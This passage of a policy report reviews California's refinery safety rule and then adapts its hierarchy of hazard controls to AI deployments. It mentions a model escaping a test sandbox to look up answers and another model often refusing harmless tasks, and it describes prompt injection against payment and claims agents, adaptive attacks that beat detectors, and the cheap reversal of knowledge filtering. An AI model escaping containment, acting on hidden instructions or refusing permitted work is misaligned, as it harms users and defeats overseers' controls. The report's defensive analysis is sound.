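### Evidence from Contra Costa County

To judge whether the rule could achieve such a reduction, RAND compared refineries under Contra Costa's Industrial Safety Ordinance with those in the rest of the state. The county's refineries had no major incidents in 51 refinery-years (one refinery-year is one refinery operating for a year). Elsewhere the rate was 6.6 per cent per refinery-year. If the county's refineries had faced the same risk, their chance of having no major incidents would have been (1 − 0.066)^51, or about 3 per cent.

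This comparison is weaker than it looks. RAND counted Chevron's Richmond refinery as outside the ordinance until 2013, although the city had a nearly identical ordinance when the pipe burst. If Richmond's record for 2002 to 2012 is counted with the refineries under the ordinance, that group had one major incident in 62 refinery-years. The chance of doing that well by luck is about 8 per cent. RAND also excluded a drowning at a county refinery that investigators had found was not work-related, but included two deaths elsewhere that it had itself classified as unrelated to process safety.

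Gonzales and colleagues conceded that the difference in incident rates was not statistically significant, but still thought a 7.3 per cent reduction "quite attainable". That seems reasonable, because the break-even point is low.

### Refinery closures

RAND's figures are forecasts from before the rule took effect. The State of California's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment (SRIA)* relied on the same figures, so it is not an independent check.

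California has lost about 20 per cent of its 2020 refining capacity, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Phillips 66 progresses California refinery shuttering plan*. Phillips 66 planned to close its Los Angeles refinery by the end of 2025, and Valero its Benicia refinery by mid-2026. Two refineries in Contra Costa County have stopped processing petroleum, so Program 4 no longer covers them, according to Contra Costa Health's *CalARP Program 4 (for petroleum refineries)*.

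The dates of these closures do not show that the rule caused them, since it applied equally to the refineries that stayed open. The Los Angeles refinery could process 138,700 barrels a day. Based on RAND's estimates, the rule would have cost it between $1.3 million and $5.1 million a year at the rates most refiners gave, and about $26 million at the highest rate. The lower figures seem too small to close a refinery of that size. A requirement to rebuild a major unit could contribute to a closure, especially if the company was already unsure whether to keep investing in the state.

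The closures may also have made accident prevention more valuable. With fewer refineries making California's blend, a long shutdown at one of them could raise prices more than before, unless importers can make up the shortfall.

### Accidents before and after 2017

RAND listed 14 major incidents between 1994 and 2015 at refineries not covered by the county ordinance, 11 of them fatal. Later accidents are hard to compare with this list because the current definition of a major incident includes events that hurt nobody. Under Program 4, an event also counts if it leads to an official order to evacuate or stay indoors.

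Martinez has had several accidents since the rule took effect. In November 2022 the refinery now owned by PBF Energy released about 24 tons of spent catalyst, a white powder that settled on cars and gardens, according to Contra Costa Health. The 2023 fire at Marathon's renewable fuel plant, which the refinery rule did not cover, caused about $350 million in damage, according to *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report* (2025).

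In February 2025, a fire at PBF's Martinez refinery burned for three days. PBF had shut down one unit for maintenance, and two contractors were to insert a metal plate into a pipe to isolate the unit from equipment that was still running. The joint they were supposed to open lay between two closed valves, in a section that operators had checked was empty. They opened a joint just outside the valves instead. The oil in that line was at 630°F (332°C), hot enough to ignite by itself, and it leaked out and caught fire within about a minute. Six workers had medical checks, but none needed hospital treatment.

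The county's consultants, JEM Advisors, found that the contractors had missed several chances to notice they were working on the wrong joint. A tag marked the correct joint, and their supervisor and a refinery operator had pointed it out with a laser. Insulation around the wrong joint kept the contractors from using the power tools they had brought, so they switched to hand tools. An operator was supposed to be present when they first opened the pipe, but they did not call one. The consultants concluded that the refinery had not supervised the contractors adequately, given their experience and training.

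JEM Advisors recommended closer supervision, better permits and more thorough checks of contractors' training, all of which are procedural safeguards. A hazard control analysis would start with whether hot oil needed to flow past the worksite at all. The refinery used the line to carry heat from one unit to another and save energy. Stopping the flow while the contractors worked might have disrupted production, but it would have removed the supply of hot oil they accidentally released.

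A pipe carrying hot oil from a furnace at Chevron's El Segundo refinery burst on the evening of 2 October 2025. Operators began an emergency shutdown within 45 seconds, and firefighters put out the resulting fire by about 7 a.m. the next morning. Chevron (2025) reported no injuries.

The company's own investigation blamed sulfidation, the same general type of corrosion as at Richmond, but in a less well understood form that occurs with little sulphur and no hydrogen. Chevron had no monitoring point where the pipe failed, and it had used the inspection strategy for ordinary sulfidation, which called for fewer monitoring points than the correct strategy. Measurements about three feet from the failure twice met the refinery's definition of a threat to the equipment, but nobody wrote the recommendation that should have followed.

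The refinery already had damage mechanism reviews, and its inspectors knew about sulfidation, but they did not check the right place. The pipe was made of steel with 5 per cent chromium, the alloy that staff at Richmond had repeatedly requested. Conditions in the two pipes were different, so the alloy might not have failed at Richmond, but a refinery cannot assume that a better alloy has solved the problem.

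Chevron's investigators recommended more inspections, clearer inspection strategies and quicker follow-up of worrying measurements, but not a different alloy. The required hazard control analysis of their recommendations should consider one.

### Why accident counts say little about the rule

California has too few refineries and too few serious accidents for anyone to measure the rule's effect directly. At a rate of three very expensive accidents in 16 years, or about 0.19 a year, the state could expect 1.5 in the rule's first eight years if the rule had no effect. A 7.3 per cent reduction would lower that to 1.4. Even without any improvement, the state would have a 22 per cent chance of having no such accidents in those eight years, assuming that accidents happen independently and at a steady rate.

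Counting less expensive incidents makes it only a little easier to tell whether refineries are safer. At RAND's rate of 6.6 per cent, eleven refineries operating for eight years (88 refinery-years) would have about six major incidents, or three if the rule halved the risk. But if the risk had not changed, the chance of three or fewer would be about 17 per cent.

The rule also took effect gradually, since the first round of analyses ran until October 2022 and some of the resulting work had to wait for a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Meanwhile, some refineries closed, others changed owners or products, and staff at Martinez told JEM Advisors they worried about declining experience among contractors. Any of these could explain a change in the accident rate.

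### Measures that would say more

Refineries already report some more frequent problems. CalEPA's *Annual California Accidental Release Prevention (CalARP) Process Safety Performance Indicator Form* (2024) has entries for monthly counts of overdue inspections and overdue recommendations from process hazard analyses. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) lists other required indicators, including temporary repairs past their replacement date. An overdue clamp on a corroding pipe, for example, would show up in these indicators before the pipe caused a fire.

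In 2019, Marathon's Martinez refinery had 148 overdue recommendations from hazard analyses, while Phillips 66 had 19 and Chevron's Richmond refinery had three, according to Contra Costa Health. Marathon's backlog looks alarming, but a refinery can have few overdue recommendations either because it carries them out promptly or because its teams recommend very little.

After the Richmond fire, the Chemical Safety Board asked California to analyse such data, identify poor performers and publish annual reports. *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2026) records that the Board closed this recommendation in March 2026 because it considered the state's response acceptable. The response described there consisted of the reporting form, training for inspectors and revised inspection checklists, with no annual comparison of refineries. CalEPA's *California Accidental Release Prevention Program* states that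 the agency has the forms for 2018 to 2024 but cannot post them all because of accessibility requirements. Anyone can request copies.

The state could get more direct evidence by totaling the recommendations in refineries' own records, especially if it broke the totals down by level of the ranking and by grounds for refusal. It could also record how much hazardous material refineries had removed, and how often teams judged an inherently safer measure infeasible when another refinery already used it. These figures would show whether the rule was changing refineries or mainly producing paperwork, though not how many accidents it had prevented.

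### What other governments require

Other governments have also had to decide whether to require companies only to study safer technology or to adopt it.

| Government | Analysis | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Plants with large quantities of especially hazardous substances must review inherently safer technology | Not required, but the company must justify a finding that a measure is infeasible |
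| Washington State | Refineries must analyse controls in order of preference | Required, as in California |
| US EPA, 2017 rule | Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills had to assess safer technology | Not required |
| US EPA, 2024 rule | Refineries and chemical plants must assess safer technology | Some plants must adopt at least one passive safeguard or an accepted alternative |
| US EPA, 2026 proposal | Would end the requirement for existing processes | Would end the requirement for existing processes |

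New Jersey's requirement grew out of a 2005 order intended to protect chemical plants from terrorism. In 2008 the state extended the review to other plants in its accident prevention programme, but left the final choice to the companies. Washington adopted a refinery rule in 2023 that closely followed California's approach, in response to the Anacortes accident.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has changed its position several times. Its 2017 rule let companies decide whether to adopt the safer technologies they identified, because the agency reasoned that they knew their own processes best. According to EPA, most of the rule's new requirements never took effect, and the agency rescinded or modified many of them in 2019.

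The 2024 rule introduced a limited duty to implement safety measures. The duty applied to refineries that use hydrofluoric acid, plants with a recent accident, and refineries and chemical plants close to one another. They had to adopt a passive safeguard, an inherently safer design, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduced risk at least as much as a passive safeguard would. A refinery could comply by building a better barrier around its acid, even if replacing the acid was feasible. EPA said the rule was needed to protect communities near industries with high accident rates.

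EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed in February 2026, would remove the safer-technology analysis and the duty to implement for existing refinery and chemical processes, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. A summary published by OMB, the White House budget office, estimates that the whole proposal would save companies $235 million to $242 million a year. It describes the changes as a way to avoid duplicating workplace safety law and to remove burdens where no specific data show that the standards reduce accidents.

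RAND lacked the same data in California, so it calculated how effective the rule would have to be to justify its cost. A similar calculation for the federal rule would compare the estimated savings with the annual cost of accidents at the plants it covers. A lack of proof that a rule prevents rare accidents is weak evidence that it doesn't, especially if many of its requirements have not yet taken effect.

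The EPA had received about 31,000 comments when the comment period closed in May 2026, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*. The law firm expected a final rule in late 2026.

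## Ranking controls on an AI deployment

California's refinery ranking starts with a hazard, so applying it to AI requires deciding what counts as one. In an AI deployment, a hazard is a capability, permission or access to data that could cause serious harm in that setting, such as skill at breaking into computers, authority to spend money or access to patients' medical records. The same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. A language model that summarises public reports can do little damage, but it could lose money if a company connected it to a bank account.

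Companies that use agents connect language models to software tools so that the models can act, for example by sending emails or searching databases. If a company's agent reads and pays suppliers' invoices, the main hazard is its permission to move money. The agent could misread an amount, or a fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice telling it to pay someone else.

Researchers have applied safety engineering to AI before. In 2016, Kush Varshney of IBM mapped strategies such as inherently safe design and procedural safeguards onto machine learning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) attributes defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection in case one fails, to safety engineering. The refinery ranking also sets the order in which to consider the layers.

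### Five levels for a deployer

The table adapts California's five levels to organisations that deploy AI.

| Level | Control on an AI deployment | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| First-order inherent safety measure | Not using AI for the task, or withholding a dangerous permission | The agent lists the payments due but has no access to the bank account |
| Second-order inherent safety measure | A narrower model, less data or smaller transaction limits | The agent pays from an account that never holds more than $500 |
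| Passive safeguard | Fixed restrictions that other software enforces | The bank pays only listed suppliers, and the agent cannot edit the list |
| Active safeguard | Detectors that must recognise harm and stop it | A program scans invoices for hidden instructions |
| Procedural safeguard | Human review, or instructions to staff or to the model | An employee approves each payment |

As at a refinery, a measure is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Withholding access to the bank account eliminates the hazard of an agent moving money, but not invoice fraud, because an employee could still pay a false invoice from the agent's list without checking it.

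Some transaction limits belong at the second level and others at the third. If the account holds only $500, the agent cannot lose more than that, even if every other control fails. A program that blocks payments above $500 is a safeguard, because the account still holds more than $500 and the program acts only after the agent attempts a payment.

Software does not quite fit California's definition of a passive safeguard, because even a program that enforces a list of approved suppliers has to run. But the program can block every account that is not on the list without recognising an attack, whereas a detector has to classify invoices as suspicious or not and can make mistakes. Instructions to the model, such as "ignore any commands in invoices", are procedural because they work only if the model follows them.

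### What developers and deployers control

A deployer can use all five levels, but it cannot make every choice within them. Its choices depend largely on whether it has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers, while an open-weight model's developer publishes them so that anyone can run the model or train it further.

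| Choice | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI for a task | Can refuse to supply a hosted model | Decides |
| Tools, permissions, data and spending limits | Can offer settings | Decides |
| Restrictions and detectors around the model | Can add them to a model it hosts | Can add its own |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Decides | Can change it if it has the weights, or if the developer offers further training |
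| What the model learned in its original training | Decides | Can only choose another model |

The deployer therefore controls most hazards that come from permissions and data, while the developer controls most of those that come from the model's abilities. The invoice company can take away its agent's access to the bank, but it cannot remove the agent's ability to work out how to commit fraud. It can choose a model with fewer dangerous abilities, although it will usually depend on the developer or outside testers to identify one.

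### Designing against prompt injection

Researchers have tested several levels of control against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, web page or invoice. The agent may then treat them as a request from its user.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues thought general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection while they relied on current language models. They proposed six designs that limit what an agent can do, so that once it has read untrusted material, nothing in that material can trigger a harmful action.

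| Design | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent cannot handle requests that nobody planned for |
| Plan then execute | The agent commits to a list of actions before reading untrusted material | Hidden text can change the contents of an email the agent was going to send anyway |
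| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get the wrong answer for itself |
| Dual model | One model uses the tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | The second model can return false information |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted data | Hidden text can corrupt the data that the program uses |
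| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model composes its reply | Hostile text in the request can still affect which action the model chooses |

These designs make agents less flexible. In one of the paper's ten case studies, an assistant finds and organises files on a computer. With full access to the computer's commands, it could do every task, but instructions in any file it read might take control of it. With a short list of fixed commands, it would be immune to this but lose most of its ability to search by meaning. Asking the user to approve each command would be tedious, and a non-programmer might not understand the commands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warned that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions.

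CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model and code-then-execute designs. When someone asks the invoice agent to pay this month's bills, a privileged model receives only that request and writes a short program to find the invoices, extract the payee and amount from each, and make the payments. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoices and supplies those details. The privileged model never reads the invoices, so text hidden in them cannot make it add a step such as emailing the company's accounts to a stranger.

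The quarantined model could still return a fraudster's account number. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and can check it against a policy before using a tool. For example, the company could require every account number to come from its own records.

CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. In a test reported in *AgentSys* (2026), the older model GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5 per cent of tasks without protection and 30.0 per cent with CaMeL, while the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 30.7 per cent to zero. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on 112 professional tasks, each of which needed several agents. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and about 27 points for the other three.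 Most failures occurred because the agent had to settle its plan before seeing the data, so it could not add a step when it found something unexpected.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested each model with 949 attempted attacks on a different set of tasks. They did not use CaMeL's optional policies on data.

| Model | Tasks completed with no attack or protection | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent |
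|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so a deployer might ask whether restrictions outside the model are still worthwhile. Peters-Gill and colleagues cautioned that stronger attacks might have succeeded. They pointed to large-scale tests in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model they targeted.

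Adaptive attackers are a particular problem for detectors. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using attacks that another AI model revised based on earlier results. One detector stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28 per cent of the revised ones. Restrictions on the agent's actions mostly held up better, because they did not depend on how the attacker worded the instruction. Detectors were also not always less disruptive than restrictions, as two of them cut task success by a quarter to a half by removing harmless text that the agent needed.

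Attacks on poorly defended agents succeeded most often when users let the material an agent read determine what it did, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. A deployer can reduce this hazard by giving its agents narrower tasks.

These results broadly support ranking fixed restrictions above detectors, but *INFUSE* (2026) provides evidence against it. *INFUSE* adapted two systems of restrictions to agents that type commands directly into a computer. A simplified version of CaMeL made almost no difference to the success of attacks. Progent, which limits an agent to the tools its task requires, gave no measurable security benefit and cut task success by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models for which the paper had figures. Only a model that its developer had trained to resist prompt injection did measurably better.

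Ma and colleagues had found that Progent worked well and reduced task success by at most seven percentage points. The different settings probably explain much of the disagreement. An agent whose tools each do one thing, such as sending an email, is easier to restrict than one that can type any command. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues pointed out that even an agent that can only find and move files could move confidential ones to a public drive. A fixed restriction should rank above detectors only if it blocks the dangerous action.

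### Single agents and teams

Protection can also fail when a deployer divides work among several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent searched a database of job applicants, another summarised the results, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. Each agent had its own CaMeL protection. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted, but the third received the summary as part of its instructions and sent the email. After the researchers changed the system to pass data and instructions between agents separately, no attack succeeded on any of the five models.

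Teams of AI agents can behave less safely than single agents even without an attacker. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write software that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and typically repeated each test about 30 times.

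With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for the other two models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that is safe at one job will be safe at another.

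On the sepsis task, much of the problem was that no agent took responsibility for the whole system. Team members were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients, or fix it if they noticed. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap on this task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one agent the job of making the whole system safe, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis results back to the single agent's level. It also closed most of the gap on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, which remained eight points behind.

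Using one agent instead of nine is a simplification, like moving Kletz's valve, and would count as a second-order measure. Appointing a safety lead is procedural, yet in this study it often worked about as well. A single agent also needs every permission the job requires, whereas a team can divide those permissions so that an attacker who misleads one agent gains less. A deployer should consider the simpler design first but would need to test both designs.

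### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can reduce a hazard before deployment by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on general text after removing material related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of keywords, about 8 per cent of the total. A more selective version ran some of these documents through a second program to check whether they were dangerous. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

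The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the relevant science. The filtered models were still resistant to relearning it after 10,000 rounds of this training, whereas a few hundred rounds undid earlier methods that suppressed knowledge after a model had learned it.

Someone who has the weights can still overcome that resistance cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 in computing time, if a suitable set of documents was available. They also removed viruses from the training data of models that analyse proteins, and found that restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi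 (2026), in *DETER*, made removal more durable by suppressing medical knowledge while training a model with a billion weights. Restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much training text as after filtering alone.

A deployer can also undo a developer's removal of dangerous knowledge without changing the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer the dangerous questions when given a passage containing the answer. A company that connects such a model to a search engine may restore part of the hazard if the information is easy to find.

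The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and trial-and-error training tasks but kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A version without these cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws. The released model solved 81 per cent and its predecessor, K3, solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

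One likely reason is that Moonshot AI did not start from scratch. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the model would have kept much of what K3 knew. Removing a capability that a model already has is extremely hard, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Moonshot also deliberately kept general coding skill, which helps with hacking.

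Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, rather than to eliminate the hazard. Moonshot reports that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent, so the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it. This may limit how much the release adds to the existing danger. But a company that deploys K3.1 Pro still has a highly capable hacking model on its systems, and should treat that ability as a hazard.

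### Where the levels are unclear

Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests. Although this training changes the model itself, it is closer to an active safeguard than to an inherent safety measure. The dangerous knowledge stays in the model, which has to recognise each harmful request, much as a detector does. Attackers can get around refusals with carefully worded prompts, and someone with the weights can remove them with a little further training. A trained model can also refuse too little or too much. British and American government testers found that K3 helped with hacking without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, while Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks.

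Filtering a hosted model's training data comes close to meeting California's standard of a "permanent and inseparable" reduction in hazard, because users cannot retrain the model. If the model's weights are open, anyone with $100 and the right documents might reverse the filtering. Filtering could therefore rank differently depending on who has the weights.

Using a weaker model is also hard to rank. It would be a second-order measure if the model were less able to cause deliberate harm, as it may be, but a weaker model may also make more mistakes. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without protection, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite followed only 2.1 per cent of attackers' instructions, while the much more capable GPT-4.1 followed 36.1 per cent. But Flash Lite completed only about a quarter of its ordinary tasks, so it probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks too. The strongest models resisted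 attacks nearly as well as Flash Lite or better, and did far more useful work. Weaker models also tended to lose more performance under CaMeL, so a deployer that chose one for safety might find it harder to add strong restrictions.

Whether a weaker model is safer depends on which hazard matters most. A small model with no knowledge of hacking may be a sensible choice for an agent that sorts customers' emails. But if the agent checks prescriptions, errors are the main danger, and a weaker model would make them more likely. A narrower model is a better candidate for the second level if it lacks the dangerous ability but does the job as well as a general one.

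The hardest case is a hazardous capability that is also the service the customer wants. A security company may want an AI model to find flaws in its clients' software, and the same skill would help a criminal. Moonshot has argued that open-weight models can help organisations secure older software that gets little attention. Removing the model's ability to find flaws would make it useless for this work, just as petrol that couldn't burn would be useless as fuel.

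Developers could offer different versions of a model to different customers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to concentrate a type of knowledge in particular weights during training. The developer can then delete those weights to produce a safer model for general use and keep the full version for trusted users. The researchers demonstrated this only on small models, with harmless stand-ins such as knowledge of Spanish. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a developer could instead leave dangerous knowledge out of a hosted model and let trusted users connect it to a restricted database.

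The security company can also reduce the hazard by limiting where the model uses its skill. It could give the agent a copy of the client's software, with no passwords to the client's real systems, and run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. The sandbox is a passive safeguard and can fail. Constantin reported that K3 escaped from one during a test in August 2026 and looked up the answers online. Running the agent on a computer with no network connection would be safer, but the agent could not look up newly discovered flaws.

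## What an equivalent duty would require of an AI deployer

A ranking of controls changes little unless companies have to act on it. A duty as strong as California's would need an AI version of each clause in the refinery rule, as published by the California Department of Industrial Relations. The version below is this report's own, not an existing law or an official proposal, and its thresholds and deadlines are illustrative.

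### An insurer's claims agent

Suppose an insurer uses an agent, built on a hosted model, to handle small claims. The agent reads claimants' emails, looks up their policies and pays valid claims of up to $5,000. It handles 40,000 emails a month. One email in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction to pay money that the insurer does not owe, and 5 per cent of these attacks succeed.

The insurer would receive 40,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4 hostile emails a month and make 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 wrongful payments, or about one every five months. If each successful attack produces one payment, the expected loss is at most 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000 a month. A $500 limit per payment would cut that maximum to $100 a month.

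All these figures are invented, but 5 per cent is a plausible success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by a team led by the security company Gray Swan AI, describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models. About 3 per cent succeeded, ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *LivePI* (2026) tested attacks with goals such as transferring cryptocurrency and forwarding private mail. Hostile emails succeeded 2 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but these rates are rough because each model received only 50 such emails.

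| Share of attacks that succeed | Wrongful payments a month | Maximum expected loss a month | With a $500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.02 | $100 | $10 |
| 5% | 0.2 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 8.5% | 0.34 | $1,700 | $170 |
| 20% | 0.8 | $4,000 | $400 |

The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models and found that attackers succeeded more often when they aimed for a wrong result close to the agent's real task. On one set of tests, single attempts of this kind succeeded 3 to 16 per cent of the time, compared with at most 2 per cent for single attempts with a standard fixed goal. With three attempts, the range rose to 8 to 32 per cent. An inflated payment on a genuine claim is close to the agent's real task, so an insurer that tested only for payments to strangers could badly underestimate its losses.

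The agent can also look up the records of any of the insurer's 200,000 policyholders. Suppose that one hostile email in 100 asks for all these records instead of money, and that a full leak would cost $10 million. At the same success rate, the insurer should expect 4 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.002 leaks a month, or about one every 42 years. The expected loss is $20,000 a month, which is 20 times the loss from wrongful payments. A limit on payments would not reduce it.

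### Which deployments the duty would cover

The refinery rule applies to one easily identified industry. Insurers, hospitals and schools can all deploy the same AI model, so an AI duty would have to define its scope by what a system can do. It could cover any deployment capable of causing a major incident.

One part of the refinery definition would work well for AI agents. It treats vessels as a single process if they are connected, or if an accident in one could affect another. Agents that exchange data or instructions should count as a single deployment for the same reason. Otherwise the insurer could have one agent read emails and another make payments, and argue that neither was dangerous alone.

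An AI duty would also need an exemption for testing. CalEPA's *Final Proposed Regulation Text* (2026), which amended the parallel Program 4 rules, exempts laboratories that a qualified person supervises, but not pilot plants. Under a similar exemption, the insurer could test its agent on made-up claims without a hazard control analysis, but a trial with 500 real customers would need one.

The definition of a major incident needs the largest change. If an AI duty covered only physical harm, as the refinery rule does, it would miss both the wrongful payments and the leak. Program 4, which also counts evacuation orders, is a precedent for a wider test. An AI duty could also count the exposure of confidential records about at least 10,000 people, or a loss of at least $1 million from a single cause.

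| Event at the insurer | Possible harm | Major incident under the wider test? |
|---|---|---|
| One wrongful payment | $5,000 | No |
| One trick that works 300 times over a weekend | $1.5 million | Yes |
| The same trick, when software limits each payment to $500 | $150,000, or $1.5 million if the limit fails | Yes |
| The same trick, when the agent's account never holds more than $100,000 | $100,000 | No |
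| A leak of every policy record | 200,000 people | Yes |

Attackers could realistically use one trick repeatedly. The Gray Swan AI team found attack strategies that worked on several families of models and on 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours they tested. The average of 0.2 wrongful payments a month is therefore a poor guide to how many could be made on the worst weekend.

The software limit does not take the insurer below the threshold because Program 4 defines a hazard by what could happen "if unmitigated". An AI duty should use the same test, so that safeguards do not affect what it covers. The small account does take the payments below the threshold, because the agent cannot spend more than the account holds. An insurer that set up such an account before launch would not have to analyse the payments any further, which would give companies a reason to reduce hazards early. The insurer would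 still have to analyse the agent's access to records.

### What would trigger an analysis

Most of the refinery triggers would also apply to AI deployers. A deployer would do a hazard control analysis before launching a new system, before a major change, after a major incident and at regular intervals. The interval should be one year instead of five, because models and attacks change quickly.

Model updates are the hardest trigger to adapt. A refinery can replace a pipe with an identical one without an analysis, because the new pipe should behave like the old one. But a new version of a model may do the same job as the old one and still react differently to a hostile email. A full analysis of every update, though, could take up nearly all of the team's time.

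Kern County's public health department faced a similar problem with minor changes at chemical plants. It suggested to CalEPA that a plant could document a risk ranking to show whether a change needed an analysis. The idea would suit AI, though CalEPA did not adopt it. The insurer could run each new version on a fixed set of ordinary and hostile claims and do a full analysis only if the results were worse than a limit set in advance.

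The set of test emails would have to be large. If the success rate of attacks rose from 5 to 8 per cent, a test with 1,000 hostile emails would show about 80 successes instead of 50, which is unlikely to be chance. A test with 50 emails would show about four instead of two or three, a difference that could easily be chance.

A refinery also decides when to replace its own pipes, but the developer of a hosted model can change it without asking the deployer. The duty should therefore require deployers to use a version that the developer will not change without advance notice, perhaps of 30 days.

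The refinery rule's older definition of a major change, which includes anything that worsens a hazard, would suit AI better than Program 4's newer one. For AI, the older definition would cover a new tool, a new source of data, a wider permission or a higher limit. The newer definition would work badly because it depends on safe operating limits. The insurer could switch to a much less secure model without exceeding its $5,000 payment limit, so the switch would not count as a major change.

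Removing a control should count too. Contra Costa's health department warned CalEPA that a definition focused on adding equipment might miss the removal of something critical. It also said many refineries let staff bypass a safety system for up to 72 hours using only an internal form. A similar allowance would be dangerous for the insurer. If staff turned off a detector for a weekend to clear a backlog, an attacker could empty the account before Monday. The agent should therefore not be able to pay anyone while the detector is off.

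### The team and its sources

The insurer's equivalent of a refinery team would include an engineer who built or maintains the agent, someone trained in the method of analysis, and a claims handler. A security specialist should also be a full member, whereas a refinery team can just consult corrosion specialists.

After a few years, the agent may have replaced all of the insurer's claims handlers. Under the duty, an employee who deals with the agent's mistakes or with customers' complaints could then take their place on the team. Most of the harm would fall on claimants, but they have no seat on a team designed to represent workers. An insurer could invite a consumer organisation to comment on the hazards, but confidential information shared with outsiders would need some protection. Everyone should get at least 72 hours' notice of meetings, as Contra Costa's officials wanted for refineries.

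Before any analysis, a refinery must compile written information about the process, including the "maximum intended inventory" of hazardous material, the safe operating limits and what happens outside them. For the insurer, the equivalent inventory would be the most money and the most records that the agent could reach. Many companies may not know these figures, because an agent often inherits the permissions of whoever set it up.

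Refineries can take much of their information about chemicals from standard safety data sheets. A developer's documentation could only partly serve a similar purpose, because a model's resistance to attack depends on its instructions and tools, whereas a chemical's boiling point at a given pressure is the same at every plant. The insurer would therefore have to test its own agent.

If no recognised engineering standard exists for a piece of equipment, the refinery rule also says the company must document that it designed the equipment safely and operates it safely. This clause could apply to AI deployers unchanged, and they would probably need it more often than refineries do.

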